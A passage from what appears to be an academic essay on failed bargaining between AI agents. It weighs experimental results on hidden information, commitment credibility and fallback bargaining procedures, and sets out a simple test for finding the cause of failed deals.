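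An agent told to maximise can still fail, as GPT-4o-mini's results show, and it cannot learn from that instruction which of several profitable prices the other side expects. In the auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues, exact figures lowered the gains of nine of the ten models, so a mediator who blamed hidden information and disclosed everything would have made matters worse.

Clifton and colleagues warn that making commitments more credible could also encourage agents to make more threats. For incompatible demands, they suggest instead that agents agree in advance to a second bargaining procedure that applies only if their first commitments clash. This might have saved the deal between the two firms in our example. But if the second procedure gave generous terms to an agent that had demanded too much in the first, both agents would have a reason to do so.

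These objections are compatible with testing private information and enforcement first, since both tests are inexpensive to run on AI agents. Keeping either diagnosis after it fails its test would be a mistake. Suppose one bargain fails in 95 of 100 reruns with hidden figures and in 95 of 100 with everything disclosed. The rates are equal, as they nearly were in Quek's experiment, but here they are so high that at most about 5% of the failures with hidden figures depended on the figures being hidden. The observer should look for another cause.
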